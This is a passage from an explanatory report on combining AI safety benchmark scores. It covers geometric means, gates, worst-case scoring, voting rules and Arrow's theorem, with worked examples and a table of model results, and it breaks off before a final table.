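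old index = (L + S + Y) / 3

new index = (L × S × Y)^(1/3)

UNDP wanted to stop high income from fully making up for poor health in a country's Human Development Index score. Zambrano (2011), in *An Axiomatization of the Human Development Index*, explains that the new formula, a geometric mean, penalizes uneven achievements as well as low ones. The effect is often small. For example, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) list Benin's values as 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. Their geometric mean is 0.515, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.525.

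The effect is much larger when one value is close to zero. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income would make up for losing a year of life expectancy. In the richest countries it was about $9,000 per person a year. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the index, it was $0.51, so a policy that shortened lives by a year and raised annual incomes by 52 cents per person would have raised the country's score.

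This follows from multiplying the three values. Zimbabwe's income value was about 0.01, so even a large improvement in health raised the product very little. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, cites another of Ravallion's calculations, that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country. Anand argues that an extra year of life should count equally everywhere and recommends returning to the arithmetic mean.

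Rodríguez, who was head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that a country that has just suffered a health crisis should give health more priority than before, and that the old formula didn't reflect this. He also thought the critics exaggerated the practical effect, since the new formula lowered sub-Saharan Africa's average only from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average.

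*The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the index Ravallion favored has more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but ranks countries less sensibly. A rule can therefore produce a reasonable ranking while putting implausible values on individual changes.

Anand's objection applies to safety scores too. Suppose a developer raises Model A's privacy score from 92 to 100. The model's geometric mean rises by 0.9 points if its weapons score is 40, by 0.6 if that score is 1, and not at all if it is 0. But a patient whose records stay private benefits equally in all three cases. If the combined score is meant to measure total harm, a weighted average is better. The geometric mean makes more sense if each hazard is a condition that a model must meet before anyone can use it, because progress on one condition is worth little while another remains unmet.

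A single zero also makes the whole geometric mean zero. In its gender index, which is based on geometric means, UNDP replaced a share of 0% women in parliament with 0.1%. Anand asks why it did not choose 0.01% or some other small number. If Model A scored 0 on weapons, replacing the zero with 1, 0.1 or 0.01 would give it a geometric mean of 54, 40 or 30. Min–max scaling makes the problem worse because it gives a zero to the lowest-scoring model on each benchmark. Each of the three invented models is lowest on at least one benchmark, so all three would have a geometric mean of zero.

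UNDP still uses an arithmetic mean within education, averaging the schooling adults have had with the schooling children can expect. It lets one make up for the other because many poorer countries have adults with little schooling but are working to enroll every child. Evaluators can similarly average benchmarks that test the same hazard, then use a stricter rule to combine scores across hazards.

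### Gates and rules that resemble them

A gate doesn't use exchange rates between scores, because nothing can make up for failing it. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies gates to the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. A recommended action must pass five levels of checks, including whether the evidence supports it, whether the model has the authority to propose it and what a simulation predicts would happen. Actions that fail any level get no overall score, and the rest are compared on usefulness.

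This design keeps a failed action from appearing in a ranking with a respectable score. It also accounts for cases where a correct diagnosis leads to a dangerous recommendation, such as one based on a faulty sensor.

A gate stops high scores from making up for a low one only when the low score is below the gate's threshold. With a gate of 75 on weapons help, Models B and C both pass, and the average then ranks C first even though it scores 7 points lower than B on weapons. With a gate of 80, C fails by 2 points, and its five scores of 99 don't affect the result. The evaluator has to be able to defend letting a 2-point shortfall decide the outcome, which an average would have avoided.

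Some rules that their designers call gates still allow compensation. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit, which tests AI agents together with the software that gives them tools and permissions. They score each task as follows:

score = safety × (0.7 × completion + 0.15 × valid actions + 0.15 × stability)

Here safety measures how well the agent kept to its limits on tools, data and communication. The researchers describe it as a "multiplicative safety gate," and an agent with a safety value of zero scores zero overall. But above zero, a less safe agent can still outscore a safer one. An agent with perfect task results and a safety value of 0.5 scores 0.5, while one with a safety value of 0.9 and half marks on everything else scores 0.45.

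### The Systemic Risk Index

The first section introduced the Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues. Readers can switch it between an average and a worst case to see how a stricter rule changes real results.

The researchers varied each item in four ways: they paraphrased it, made it more or less formal, framed it differently, and asked the model to reconsider its answer. They also placed it in a simulated workplace, with documents and instructions for the model. The original wording doesn't count toward the final score, because models may have seen it in training.

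The average score is the mean of two results, one for the rewordings and one for the workplace scenarios. For the worst-case score, the researchers take the model's lowest score on any of these versions of each item and average these over all the items.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 65.4 | 18.4 |
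| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

All 18 models scored lower in the worst case, but only five of the 153 pairs of models changed order in the ranking. The rule therefore matters much more for deciding whether a model is good enough than for choosing the best one.

Llama 3.1 8B is the main exception. It has nearly the same average as Gemma 4 31B but scores 14 points lower in the worst case, so its failures are spread over more items. If each of five responses had an independent 72% chance of being safe, a model would respond safely all five times on only about 20% of items. Both models did better than that, which suggests that their failures tend to cluster on the same items, especially Gemma's. (This comparison treats every item as pass or fail, and some of the benchmarks use finer scales.)

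Part of the drop may come from faulty rewording. A person compared 96 of the new versions with the originals and judged that 83% tested the same harm. For harmful manipulation, only half of the sampled paraphrases and formality changes did. One bad version in five has a limited effect on an average, but it alone can determine an item's worst-case score.

The index also takes the worst case only within each item. The published company-level scores match a plain average of the benchmarks in each risk category, followed by a plain average of the four categories, so good scores can still hide bad ones. In the worst-case view, Google's models scored 97.2 on HarmBench's direct requests for chemical or biological harm but only 24.6 on SOSBench, which tests requests for more specific help with weapons. The average is 60.9, and the dashboard shows a B- for Google in this category.

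Readers can also adjust how much a model's general capability counts against it:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's result on a general intelligence index from the company Artificial Analysis, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula is a weighted geometric mean of safety and lack of capability. The mean depends only on safety at w = 0 and only on capability at w = 1.

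Suppose one model has a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60, while another has a safety score of 60 and a capability score of 10. The first ranks higher at w = 0, but the second overtakes it once w exceeds one-third. At w = 0.5, the first scores 60 and the second about 73.

The formula penalizes capability because a capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. But it does this even to a model that never misbehaves. A model with a safety score of 100 and a capability of 60 gets only 63 at w = 0.5. The formula also assumes that a general index is a good proxy for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge of virology, and that the index's points have a fixed meaning. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) argues for reporting capability and behavior separately, which avoids these assumptions.

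Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and rate 13 statements about it from 1 to 5. The following figures count ratings of 4 or 5:

| Statement, in brief | People agreeing, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
| I can tell whether I am seeing an average or a worst case | 17 |
| I understand how that choice can change a ranking | 14 |
| I understand how capability weights affect the ranking | 16 |
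| It is clear that one score can't show an organization is safe | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

Survey respondents were much more confident that they could read the score than that they understood its limits. The sample was small and made up of people who were easy to recruit. The survey also asked what they thought they understood without testing them, so their actual understanding may well have been worse. A dashboard can give readers a stricter rule without making clear what that rule leaves out.

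### When the minimum picks out noise

Scoring a model by its lowest benchmark result would avoid the averaging that gives Google its B-, but the lowest result is sensitive to chance. Suppose a model has a true safety score of 90 on each of ten 100-item tests. Individual results will typically vary by about 3 points, and the lowest of the ten will be about 85 on average. With 40 such tests, the lowest will average about 83. The model is equally safe in both cases but looks worse with 40 tests because there are more chances for an unlucky result.

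Developers could exploit this by running fewer tests. A model with three published results tends to have a higher minimum score than an identical model with thirty. Larger tests reduce the problem. With ten tests of 1,000 items each, the expected minimum is about 88.5.

Gates on many benchmarks have the same weakness. If the model with a true score of 90 had to reach 85 on all ten smaller tests, it would fail at least one about a third of the time.

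Marchenko and Somov measured this effect in text classification tests in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026). They compared prompts by a language model's accuracy on its worst group of texts, such as comments about one identity or sentences from one genre. In one experiment, 17 of 22 prompts significantly improved accuracy on the whole test. When the researchers divided the same answers into ten random groups and compared the prompts by their worst group, none of the 17 improvements remained significant.

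Which group scores worst can also depend on chance. In a test on toxic comments, the group with the lowest accuracy stayed the lowest in fewer than half of the resampled data sets. In two other tests, the lowest group stayed the lowest about nine times out of ten. Evaluators can check whether their own results have this problem by resampling them.

A minimum can also hide progress. In another of these tests, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, the weakest language, by 6.1 points. The minimum rose by only 2.4 points because German became the weakest language, after a small drop that may have been due to chance.

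Averaging the worst quarter of the groups gave more repeatable results, but mainly because it ranked the prompts in almost the same order as the ordinary mean did. Marchenko and Somov therefore don't consider it a solution.

Low scores may also contain more grading errors. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested 12 models on disguised harmful requests and had a person recheck a tenth of the responses. The automatic judge agreed with that person least on the models that failed most often. If this is true of safety benchmarks generally, taking the minimum score will tend to mean relying on the least reliable one.

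A benchmark can also have low scores because it is unusually strict or measures something debatable. One benchmark in the Systemic Risk Index asks a model about human rights twice, telling it first to defend individual liberty and then to defend state authority. A large difference between the answers counts as a failure, though it may partly show that the model follows instructions. In the worst-case view, xAI's models score 0.2 on this benchmark. Ranking companies by their lowest graded benchmark would put xAI below Meta, whose lowest score is 10.4, even though xAI leads Meta 59.6 to 33.9 overall and in all four risk categories.

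The minimum score is most appropriate when an attacker can choose the weakest point. Someone who wants help with a weapon can try several wordings of the same request and needs only one to work, so the worst result across those wordings is close to the real risk. This reasoning does not apply to separate hazards, because a weakness in privacy does not help someone build a weapon. Using the minimum across hazards needs a different justification, such as a rule that a model must be acceptable on each one.

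Evaluators can keep most of the caution and remove much of the noise by retesting the lowest benchmark with new items. In the ten-test example, the first minimum averages about 85 because it is the unluckiest of ten results. A new test of the same hazard would average 90, because nobody selected it for being low. If Model A scored about 40 again on a second set of weapons items, bad luck would no longer plausibly explain the low score.

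## Ranking models by votes across benchmarks, and Arrow's theorem

The mean, the minimum and the rules between them all use the size of each score, so the evaluator has to put the scores on a common scale first. Using only the order of the models on each benchmark removes that need. A model that resists attackers better than another ranks higher whether the benchmark reports a percentage, a harm rating from 1 to 5 or the number of attempts an attacker needed. The evaluator only has to know whether higher or lower scores are safer, so even a test of dangerous virology knowledge, which has no safe score, can contribute a ranking.

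Elections pose the same problem of combining rankings, and people have studied it for centuries. In *VOTE'N'RANK*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) treat each benchmark as a voter and each model as a candidate. They argue that adding up scores assumes they are comparable, which is hard to defend when some measure accuracy and others measure how much computing power a model uses.

The drawback is that votes ignore the margin of victory. Model A scores 40 on weapons help to Model C's 78 and loses one vote, but it would lose the same one vote if it had scored 77. Even a gap of 0.01 points, like the one between Fable 5.1 and the best Claude model under the chat product's instructions, would be enough to decide a benchmark's vote.

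### Three voting rules

Pairwise majority is the rule that one model beats another if it does better on more benchmarks. An evaluator compares every pair of models this way and looks for an order that fits all the results. For the three invented models, the results are:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks won against A | | 1 | 6 |
| Benchmarks won against B | 7 | | 5 |
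| Benchmarks won against C | 2 | 3 | |
| Total wins, out of 16 | 9 | 4 | 11 |
| Mean win rate | 56% | 25% | 69% |

Model C beats A by 6 to 2 and B by 5 to 3, and A beats B by 7 to 1. Pairwise majority therefore ranks C first, A second and B last.

The last row of the table is the mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats on a benchmark, averaged over all benchmarks. Model C faces two other models on eight benchmarks and wins 11 of these 16 comparisons, or 69%. If there are no tied scores, ranking models by mean win rate gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting method. A model gets 0 points for coming last on a benchmark, 1 for coming second to last, and so on, so a model's points equal the number of models it beats.

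Mean win rate is familiar from HELM, a testing framework from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). According to CRFM's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the framework entered maintenance mode in June 2026. One of its newer leaderboards, for Arabic, uses a mean score, according to CRFM.

Kemeny's rule chooses the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise benchmark results. An evaluator lists every possible order of the models and, for each pair, counts the benchmarks that ranked the two models the other way around. The order C, A, B contradicts two results that put A above C, three that put B above C and one that puts B above A, for a total of 6. The next best order, A, C, B, contradicts 10, and the worst, B, A, C, contradicts 18. So this rule also ranks the models C, A, B.

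*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) applied several voting rules to language models' rankings of one another's answers. Kemeny's rule matched human rankings best and most consistently, but it is slow with many candidates. Ten models already have about 3.6 million possible orders, and no known method is fast in every case. *Metritocracy* (2025) notes that other researchers have proposed approximating Kemeny's rule with the Borda count.

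All three rules put Model B last, even though its worst score, 85, is better than the worst score of either other model. Model B usually loses by only a few points, and no voting rule can take that into account. The Threshold rule, which Rofin and colleagues recommend to users who want few weak results, has the same problem. It picks the model that comes last on the fewest benchmarks. Model B comes last on five, C on two and A on one, so the rule picks Model A despite its score on weapons.

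Voting doesn't remove the need to choose weights either. Adding two copies of the prompt-injection benchmark to the table would give Model A 13 wins out of 20, C 11 and B 6, so A would overtake C on mean win rate. Rofin and colleagues had a similar problem when they ranked language models on performance, efficiency and fairness. They had four measures of efficiency for each task, which gave efficiency the most influence under a plain Borda count and favored small models. They addressed this by giving each group of measures a fixed weight, or by ranking the models within each group and then combining the group rankings.

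### When majorities go in a circle

Pairwise majority may fail to produce a ranking at all. Suppose three models take three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Safest | Middle | Least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | P | Q | R |
| Privacy | Q | R | P |
| Weapons help | R | P | Q |

Suppose three models, P, Q and R, are tested on prompt injection, privacy and weapons help. P beats Q on prompt injection and weapons help, Q beats R on prompt injection and privacy, and R beats P on privacy and weapons help. Whichever model a buyer chooses, another one is safer on two of the three benchmarks. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

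A buyer who compares the models two at a time might not notice the cycle. If the buyer compares P with Q and then the winner with R, the final choice is R. Starting with Q and R leads to P, and starting with R and P leads to Q. The model left out of the first comparison always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result.

All three models have a mean win rate of 50%, and three orders are equally good under Kemeny's rule. A tie seems reasonable, since each model comes first once, second once and last once.

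Cycles also occur in real results. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a cycle among three older models on formal logic questions, with accuracy, speed and length of output as the voters. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. The researchers could find a cycle in most of the subjects they examined by trying different sets of measures.

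### When a third model reverses two others

Mean win rate always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, because it gives each model a number. But the order of two models can change when a third joins the comparison. Suppose P beats Q on three of five benchmarks, so P leads by 3 wins to 2. Then R arrives. It comes below both models on the three benchmarks that P won, and between Q and P on the other two:

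| | Order on three benchmarks | Order on two benchmarks | Total wins for P | Total wins for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before R arrives | P, Q | Q, P | 3 | 2 |
| After R arrives | P, Q, R | Q, R, P | 6 | 7 |

Adding R gives P three more wins and Q five more, which puts Q ahead even though nobody has retested P or Q and R never beats Q on any benchmark. The developer of Q could have caused this deliberately by releasing R, a weaker version of Q. Critics objected that voters could manipulate Borda's method, and he reportedly replied that it was meant for honest people.

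*Beyond Arrow* ranked 15 models on a history test by their average position on accuracy, speed and length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. The paper then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than any of the 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, below GPT-3.5, although a buyer choosing between those two models would have had no reason to care about Llama 2.

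Mean win rate shares this weakness with min–max scaling. In the five-benchmark example, though, P still beats Q by 3 to 2 under pairwise majority after R is added. Kemeny's rule also keeps P ahead in this case, but in others a new model can reverse the order of two existing ones. Suppose P beats Q on four of seven benchmarks, and R is then added. The order is P > Q > R on two benchmarks, R > P > Q on two, and Q > R > P on three. Kemeny's rule now ranks the models Q > R > P, which contradicts 8 pairwise results, while the best order that keeps P above Q contradicts 10. Adding R creates a cycle of majorities (P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P), and the rule resolves it by overriding the narrowest one, which is P's lead over Q.

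Such a reversal can be reasonable. In the five-benchmark example, R falls between Q and P on both benchmarks that Q won, which is some evidence that Q's leads there are large. If P's three leads are one point each and Q's two leads are 30 points each, most people would probably call Q safer. But the number of models between two others is a poor measure of the distance between them, because a developer could release ten nearly identical models that all fall within a one-point gap.

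### What Arrow's theorem states

Each voting rule so far has a fault. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no voting rule can meet five modest-looking conditions at once.

Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's, since nobody can say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's. An evaluator who can't say how many privacy failures are as bad as one answer about weapons has a similar problem.

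The theorem concerns a fixed set of at least three models and a fixed, finite set of benchmarks. Each benchmark gives a ranking of all the models, possibly with ties. An aggregation rule takes the full list of rankings, one per benchmark, and returns an overall result. No rule meets all five of these conditions, given here in the modern form used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014):

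| Condition | Exact requirement, for voters and options | In benchmark terms |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible list of rankings. | The rule works whatever scores the models turn out to get. |
| Transitive ranking | The result compares every pair of options, and if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. | The result is a proper ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle. |
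| Pareto | If every voter ranks x strictly above y, so does the result. | A model that is safer on every benchmark ranks higher overall. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If every voter ranks x and y the same way in two lists, the results for those lists also rank x and y the same way. | The order of two models doesn't depend on how any third model scores. |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no voter such that, for every list and every pair, the result ranks x strictly above y whenever that voter does. | No single benchmark settles every comparison on which the models' scores differ. |

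Arrow required unrestricted domain, even though most of the possible lists will never occur, because people have to choose a rule before they know what the preferences will be. Someone setting up a leaderboard also has to choose a rule before seeing the scores.

Pairwise majority meets every condition except the one requiring a transitive ranking. Mean win rate and Kemeny's rule fail only independence. Strictly, independence concerns changes to a third model's scores rather than its addition to the comparison, but a small change to the five-benchmark example shows how mean win rate fails it. Suppose R is in the comparison from the start and comes last on all five benchmarks. P then leads Q by 8 wins to 7. If R improves enough to pass P on two benchmarks, Q leads P by 7 wins to 6.

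An evaluator can easily meet the other four conditions by allowing a dictatorship. For example, they could rank models by their scores on weapons help and use the remaining benchmarks only to break ties. That would be a strange way to measure safety in general, but it might suit an agency responsible only for weapons, so even the condition against dictatorship is not right for every purpose.

### Why the five conditions conflict

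One way to prove the theorem is to assume that a rule meets the first four conditions and show that one benchmark must then be a dictator. Zhang and Hardt (2024) give a proof of this kind for benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. Its main idea is the decisive set. A set of benchmarks is decisive if a model that scores higher than another on every benchmark in the set always ranks higher overall, whatever the scores on the other benchmarks. By the Pareto condition, the set of all the benchmarks is decisive. The proof shows that any decisive set with more than one benchmark contains a smaller decisive set.

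It starts with a lemma about a set of benchmarks, G, that gets its way on just one pair of models, and only when every other benchmark disagrees. Call the models P and Q, and suppose that P ranks above Q overall whenever P is ahead on every benchmark in G and behind on all the others. The lemma states that G is then decisive for every pair. To see why, add a third model, R, with these results:

- On the benchmarks in G, the order is P, Q, R.
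- On the others, Q is above both P and R, and the order of P and R can be anything.

By the assumption about G, P ranks above Q overall. Q is ahead of R on every benchmark, so by the Pareto condition Q ranks above R overall. Since the overall ranking is transitive, P must rank above R. By independence, the order of P and R can depend only on how those two compare on each benchmark. The example fixes that comparison only inside G, where P is ahead. So P ranks above R whenever P is ahead throughout G, however the two compare on the other benchmarks. Similar arguments extend this to every other pair of models.

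The next step splits a decisive set G into two smaller groups, G₁ and G₂, and considers one particular set of results:

| Benchmarks | Order of the models |
|---|---|
| Those in G₁ | P, Q, R |
| Those in G₂ | R, P, Q |
| All others | Q, R, P |

These are the same three orders that produced the cycle. P is above Q throughout G, so P ranks above Q overall. There are then two possibilities for R:

- If P ranks above R overall, G₁ has got its way against every other benchmark, because P is above R only in G₁. By the lemma, G₁ is decisive.
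- If R ranks at least as high as P overall, it must rank above Q, since P does. R is above Q only in G₂, so by the lemma G₂ is decisive.

Either way, a smaller group is decisive. Repeating the step eventually leaves a single decisive benchmark, which is a dictator. With eight benchmarks, halving the group three times is enough.

The proof uses every condition. Unrestricted domain lets us choose any benchmark results the proof needs. Independence lets us extend a conclusion about two models from one set of results to any other set in which each benchmark ranks those two models the same way as in the first. Without independence, the lemma would apply only to the particular results in the example.

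### What the theorem does not show

Arrow's theorem doesn't show that most rankings are wrong. It says that no rule can meet the conditions for every possible set of results, and a given set may cause no trouble at all. The eight invented benchmarks produce no cycle, and pairwise majority, mean win rate and Kemeny's rule all give the same order. (The next section covers conditions under which evaluators can count on a consistent ranking.)

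Agreement among several rules doesn't make their ranking right either. Model B comes last under all three rules, but a regulator worried about weapons could reasonably call it the safest. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct ranking to check the rules against.

Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply when there are only two models. A buyer who has narrowed the choice to two can count the benchmarks each one wins, with no risk of a cycle or of a third model changing the result. The buyer still has to decide whether all the benchmarks should count equally.

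Arrow's theorem doesn't cover rules that use the size of scores. A model's average score doesn't change when another model is added, so plain averages can't produce this kind of reversal. But the economist Amartya Sen showed that a similar impossibility holds for numerical scores unless they are comparable from one person to another. For benchmarks, this means that an evaluator who averages scores to avoid Arrow's theorem still has to find a common scale.

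Some philosophers doubt that the theorem applies to criteria as it does to people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Hurley argued that a moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a rule for combining criteria doesn't need to handle every possible ranking. Her argument applies fairly well to a finished table of scores, but less well to a public leaderboard, whose rule has to handle the scores of models that don't exist yet.

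People also dispute whether independence is a reasonable demand. Gerry Mackie argued that it excludes information that is relevant in the ordinary sense. In the 2000 US presidential election, it would require the order of Al Gore and George W. Bush not to depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the same ballot. It also excludes the evidence that R gave about the size of Q's leads. The condition is easier to defend when someone can add candidates at will, as AI developers can.

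### Re-ranking real leaderboards

Rofin and colleagues tested how much the choice of rule matters by recalculating the leaderboards for GLUE and SuperGLUE, two once widely used collections of language tests. The leaderboards had 30 and 22 entries, respectively. The AI systems are long out of date, but the effects of the rules are still informative.

The human baseline changed rank the most. Humans were 15th on GLUE by average score, behind 14 AI systems, but second under both Plurality, which counts only first places, and the Dowdall rule, which gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. Humans had the best score on several tasks, and these rules reward that more than an average does. On SuperGLUE, humans came first under both rules. The claim that machines had overtaken people on these tests therefore depended partly on the use of averages.

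No entry on SuperGLUE beat every other entry by pairwise majority when all the tasks had equal weight. With other weights, 10 of the 22 entries could each have done so, but the other 12 could not have under any weights. The AI system T5 could win if two of the tasks each had half the weight. A developer free to choose the weights could therefore call many different systems the best.

The researchers also measured how often a new entry reversed two others. They started with two random entries, added the rest one at a time and counted how often the order of the first two changed. These are the averages over 50 runs on GLUE, along with the number of ties that each rule produced:

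| Rule | Changes of order per run | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 1 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 6 |
| Plurality | 5.3 | 25 |
| Borda | 8.0 | 0 |
| Dowdall | 9.1 | 0 |

Copeland's rule scores each model by the number of rivals it beats by pairwise majority minus the number that beat it. It was the most stable of the voting rules on both leaderboards, although it left more entries tied than the Borda count did. Of the invented models, C scores 2, A scores 0 and B scores −2.

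Rules based on pairwise majorities are practical for safety results because they work even when some scores are missing. Developers rarely publish results on all the same benchmarks, but an evaluator can still compare each pair of models on the benchmarks they share. When Rofin and colleagues deleted scores at random, the Copeland ranking of the top seven models changed less on GLUE and SuperGLUE than a ranking by averages, for which they replaced each missing score with a median. However, real gaps are unlikely to be random, and no voting rule can recover a developer's worst results if the developer doesn't publish them.

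### Diverse tests and stable rankings

The study by Zhang and Hardt is the best-known attempt to measure the problems that Arrow's theorem raises. They asked whether a benchmark made up of many tasks can be both diverse and stable. Diversity is the amount of disagreement among the tasks about the order of the models:

diversity = 1 − W

Here W is Kendall's measure of agreement, which appeared earlier in the comparison of agent benchmarks. Diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models in the same order and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated. The eight invented benchmarks have a diversity of 0.80.

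To measure stability, Zhang and Hardt altered things that should be irrelevant and looked for the largest change they could cause in the overall ranking. They reported the share of model pairs that switched order, and the furthest any model moved as a fraction of the furthest possible move.

For benchmarks that average scores, the alteration was to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This brings the models' scores on the task closer together but, on average, leaves their order unchanged. The researchers chose the amount of noise in each task to disturb the ranking as much as possible:

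| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs that switched order | Furthest move, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

The correlation between diversity and the share of pairs that switched was 0.96. Zhang and Hardt also built two artificial extremes, one with a single task copied 100 times and one with 100 tasks of random scores. Across the real benchmarks, stability fell as diversity rose, at roughly the rate given by a straight line between these extremes. This pattern is empirical and doesn't follow from Arrow's theorem, which doesn't apply to averages.

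These alterations may not really be irrelevant. If a share α of a task's answers stays correct, every gap between models on that task shrinks to α times its original size, which affects the ranking in the same way as multiplying the task's weight by α. The researchers let α fall to about 0.01, so one task could count a hundred times as much as another. Few people would call that change trivial, so it is not surprising that the rankings moved.

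A milder test required at least half of every task's answers to stay correct, so no task could count more than twice as much as another. One of the 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard still moved about 45 places. This result is more worrying, because two careful evaluators could easily disagree by a factor of two about how much a hazard should count.

For 11 benchmarks that use mean win rate, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and added whichever weaker models changed their order most. The correlation between diversity and the share of pairs that switched order was lower, at 0.61, and missing scores made diversity harder to estimate. On more than half of these benchmarks, some model moved at least half of the maximum distance. On seven of the 11, half of the maximum distance is only two places, because they compared 26 models and the top fifth is five.

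These were language and image benchmarks, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole analysis on safety benchmarks. *BenchBench* (2024), from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the software the researchers provide for doing so. Safety rankings are probably no more stable. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed the prompts and judges in their study of 13 models, the ranks of the middle seven had standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6 places.

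An evaluator could get a very stable ranking by testing one hazard eight times, but the ranking wouldn't reflect how models do on the others. A set of safety benchmarks should cover separate hazards, so some instability in the ranking is acceptable.

### Which rules are hardest to game

Developers can also influence a ranking by training a model on the test items. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to the top. It assumes that training on a task can make the model the best at that task without improving its results on any other.

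On a leaderboard with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the typical model needed training on 22 tasks to come first by mean win rate, 13 by average score and 12 by pairwise majority. Twelve tasks are enough under pairwise majority because a model that comes first on half of the tasks can't lose to any other model. Mean win rate is harder to game, probably because the leading models already beat nearly all the others on most tasks, and a challenger has to match that on almost every task. On a smaller leaderboard with 57 subjects and 22 models, the typical model needed training on about 45 subjects under mean win rate and 16 under the average score.

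Developers can therefore release extra models to manipulate the rule that best resists training on the test. Calculating win rates against a fixed panel of older models would prevent this, but the choice of panel could then affect the ranking.

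## When a consistent ranking is possible despite Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem rules out a voting rule that works for every possible set of benchmark rankings. An evaluator can still reach a consistent result, although each way of doing so has a drawback. One way is to rely on the rankings following certain patterns. The others are to use the size of the differences between models, leave some models unranked, or compare each model with a fixed standard.

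### Patterns that prevent cycles

Suppose three models differ mainly in how readily they refuse requests. L is lenient, M is moderate and S is strict.

| Benchmark | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | S | M | L |
| Over-refusal | L | M | S |
| Borderline requests | M | S | L |

Pairwise majority ranks the models M, S, L, and each model beats the ones below it by 2 to 1. The benchmarks' rankings are single-peaked, which means one can arrange the models on a line, here from lenient to strict, so that each benchmark's ranking peaks at one point and falls as one moves away from that point in either direction.

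Single-peakedness prevents cycles because the middle one of any three models on the line never comes last. A benchmark that puts L above M must therefore rank them L, M, S. If most benchmarks put L above M, those same benchmarks also put L above S, so S can't complete a cycle by beating L. The same argument holds with L and S swapped. In the three-model cycle described earlier, each model came last once, so no line fits because any model placed in the middle would be ranked last by some benchmark.

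The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majority always gives a consistent ranking when the rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. With an even number, ties can make the result inconsistent. In a two-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adapted here to benchmarks, one benchmark ranks three models P, Q, R and the other ranks them R, P, Q. P ties with R and R ties with Q, yet P beats Q on both benchmarks. An evaluator can fix this by adding one more ranking, chosen in advance, that is single-peaked along the same line.

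In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues consider two more patterns. Rankings are group-separable if any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each benchmark ranks one whole group above the other. For example, newer models might all beat older ones at resisting attacks and all lose to them on a test of dangerous knowledge. With three models, this means one is never ranked in the middle. If the number of benchmarks is odd, a majority ranks that model either above both of the others or below both, so there is no cycle.

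The last pattern is near-unanimity, in which any two benchmarks disagree about the order of at most one pair of models. All the disagreement is then about the same two models, which are adjacent in the ranking, so the vote only has to decide which of the two ranks higher.

The three invented models fit none of these patterns, because each comes last on some benchmark and in the middle on another. They still have a consistent majority ranking, since five of the eight benchmarks put them in the same order. The patterns are therefore sufficient for consistency but not necessary. Dropping the weapons benchmark would make the rankings single-peaked, because Model A would then never come last, but that would be a bad reason to drop it.

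### How often real results fit the patterns

Gordienko and colleagues looked for these patterns in HELM's results on MMLU, which cover 23 older models and 57 subjects. They again treated each measure of performance, such as accuracy or speed, as a voter. They found cycles like the one described earlier in 51 of the 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding one model to a ranking by average position could reverse the order of two others.

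For the main test, they combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of measures, which gave 3,486 settings. The measures were four versions of accuracy, plus time and length. The following table gives the share of settings in which a pattern held for all 57 subjects:

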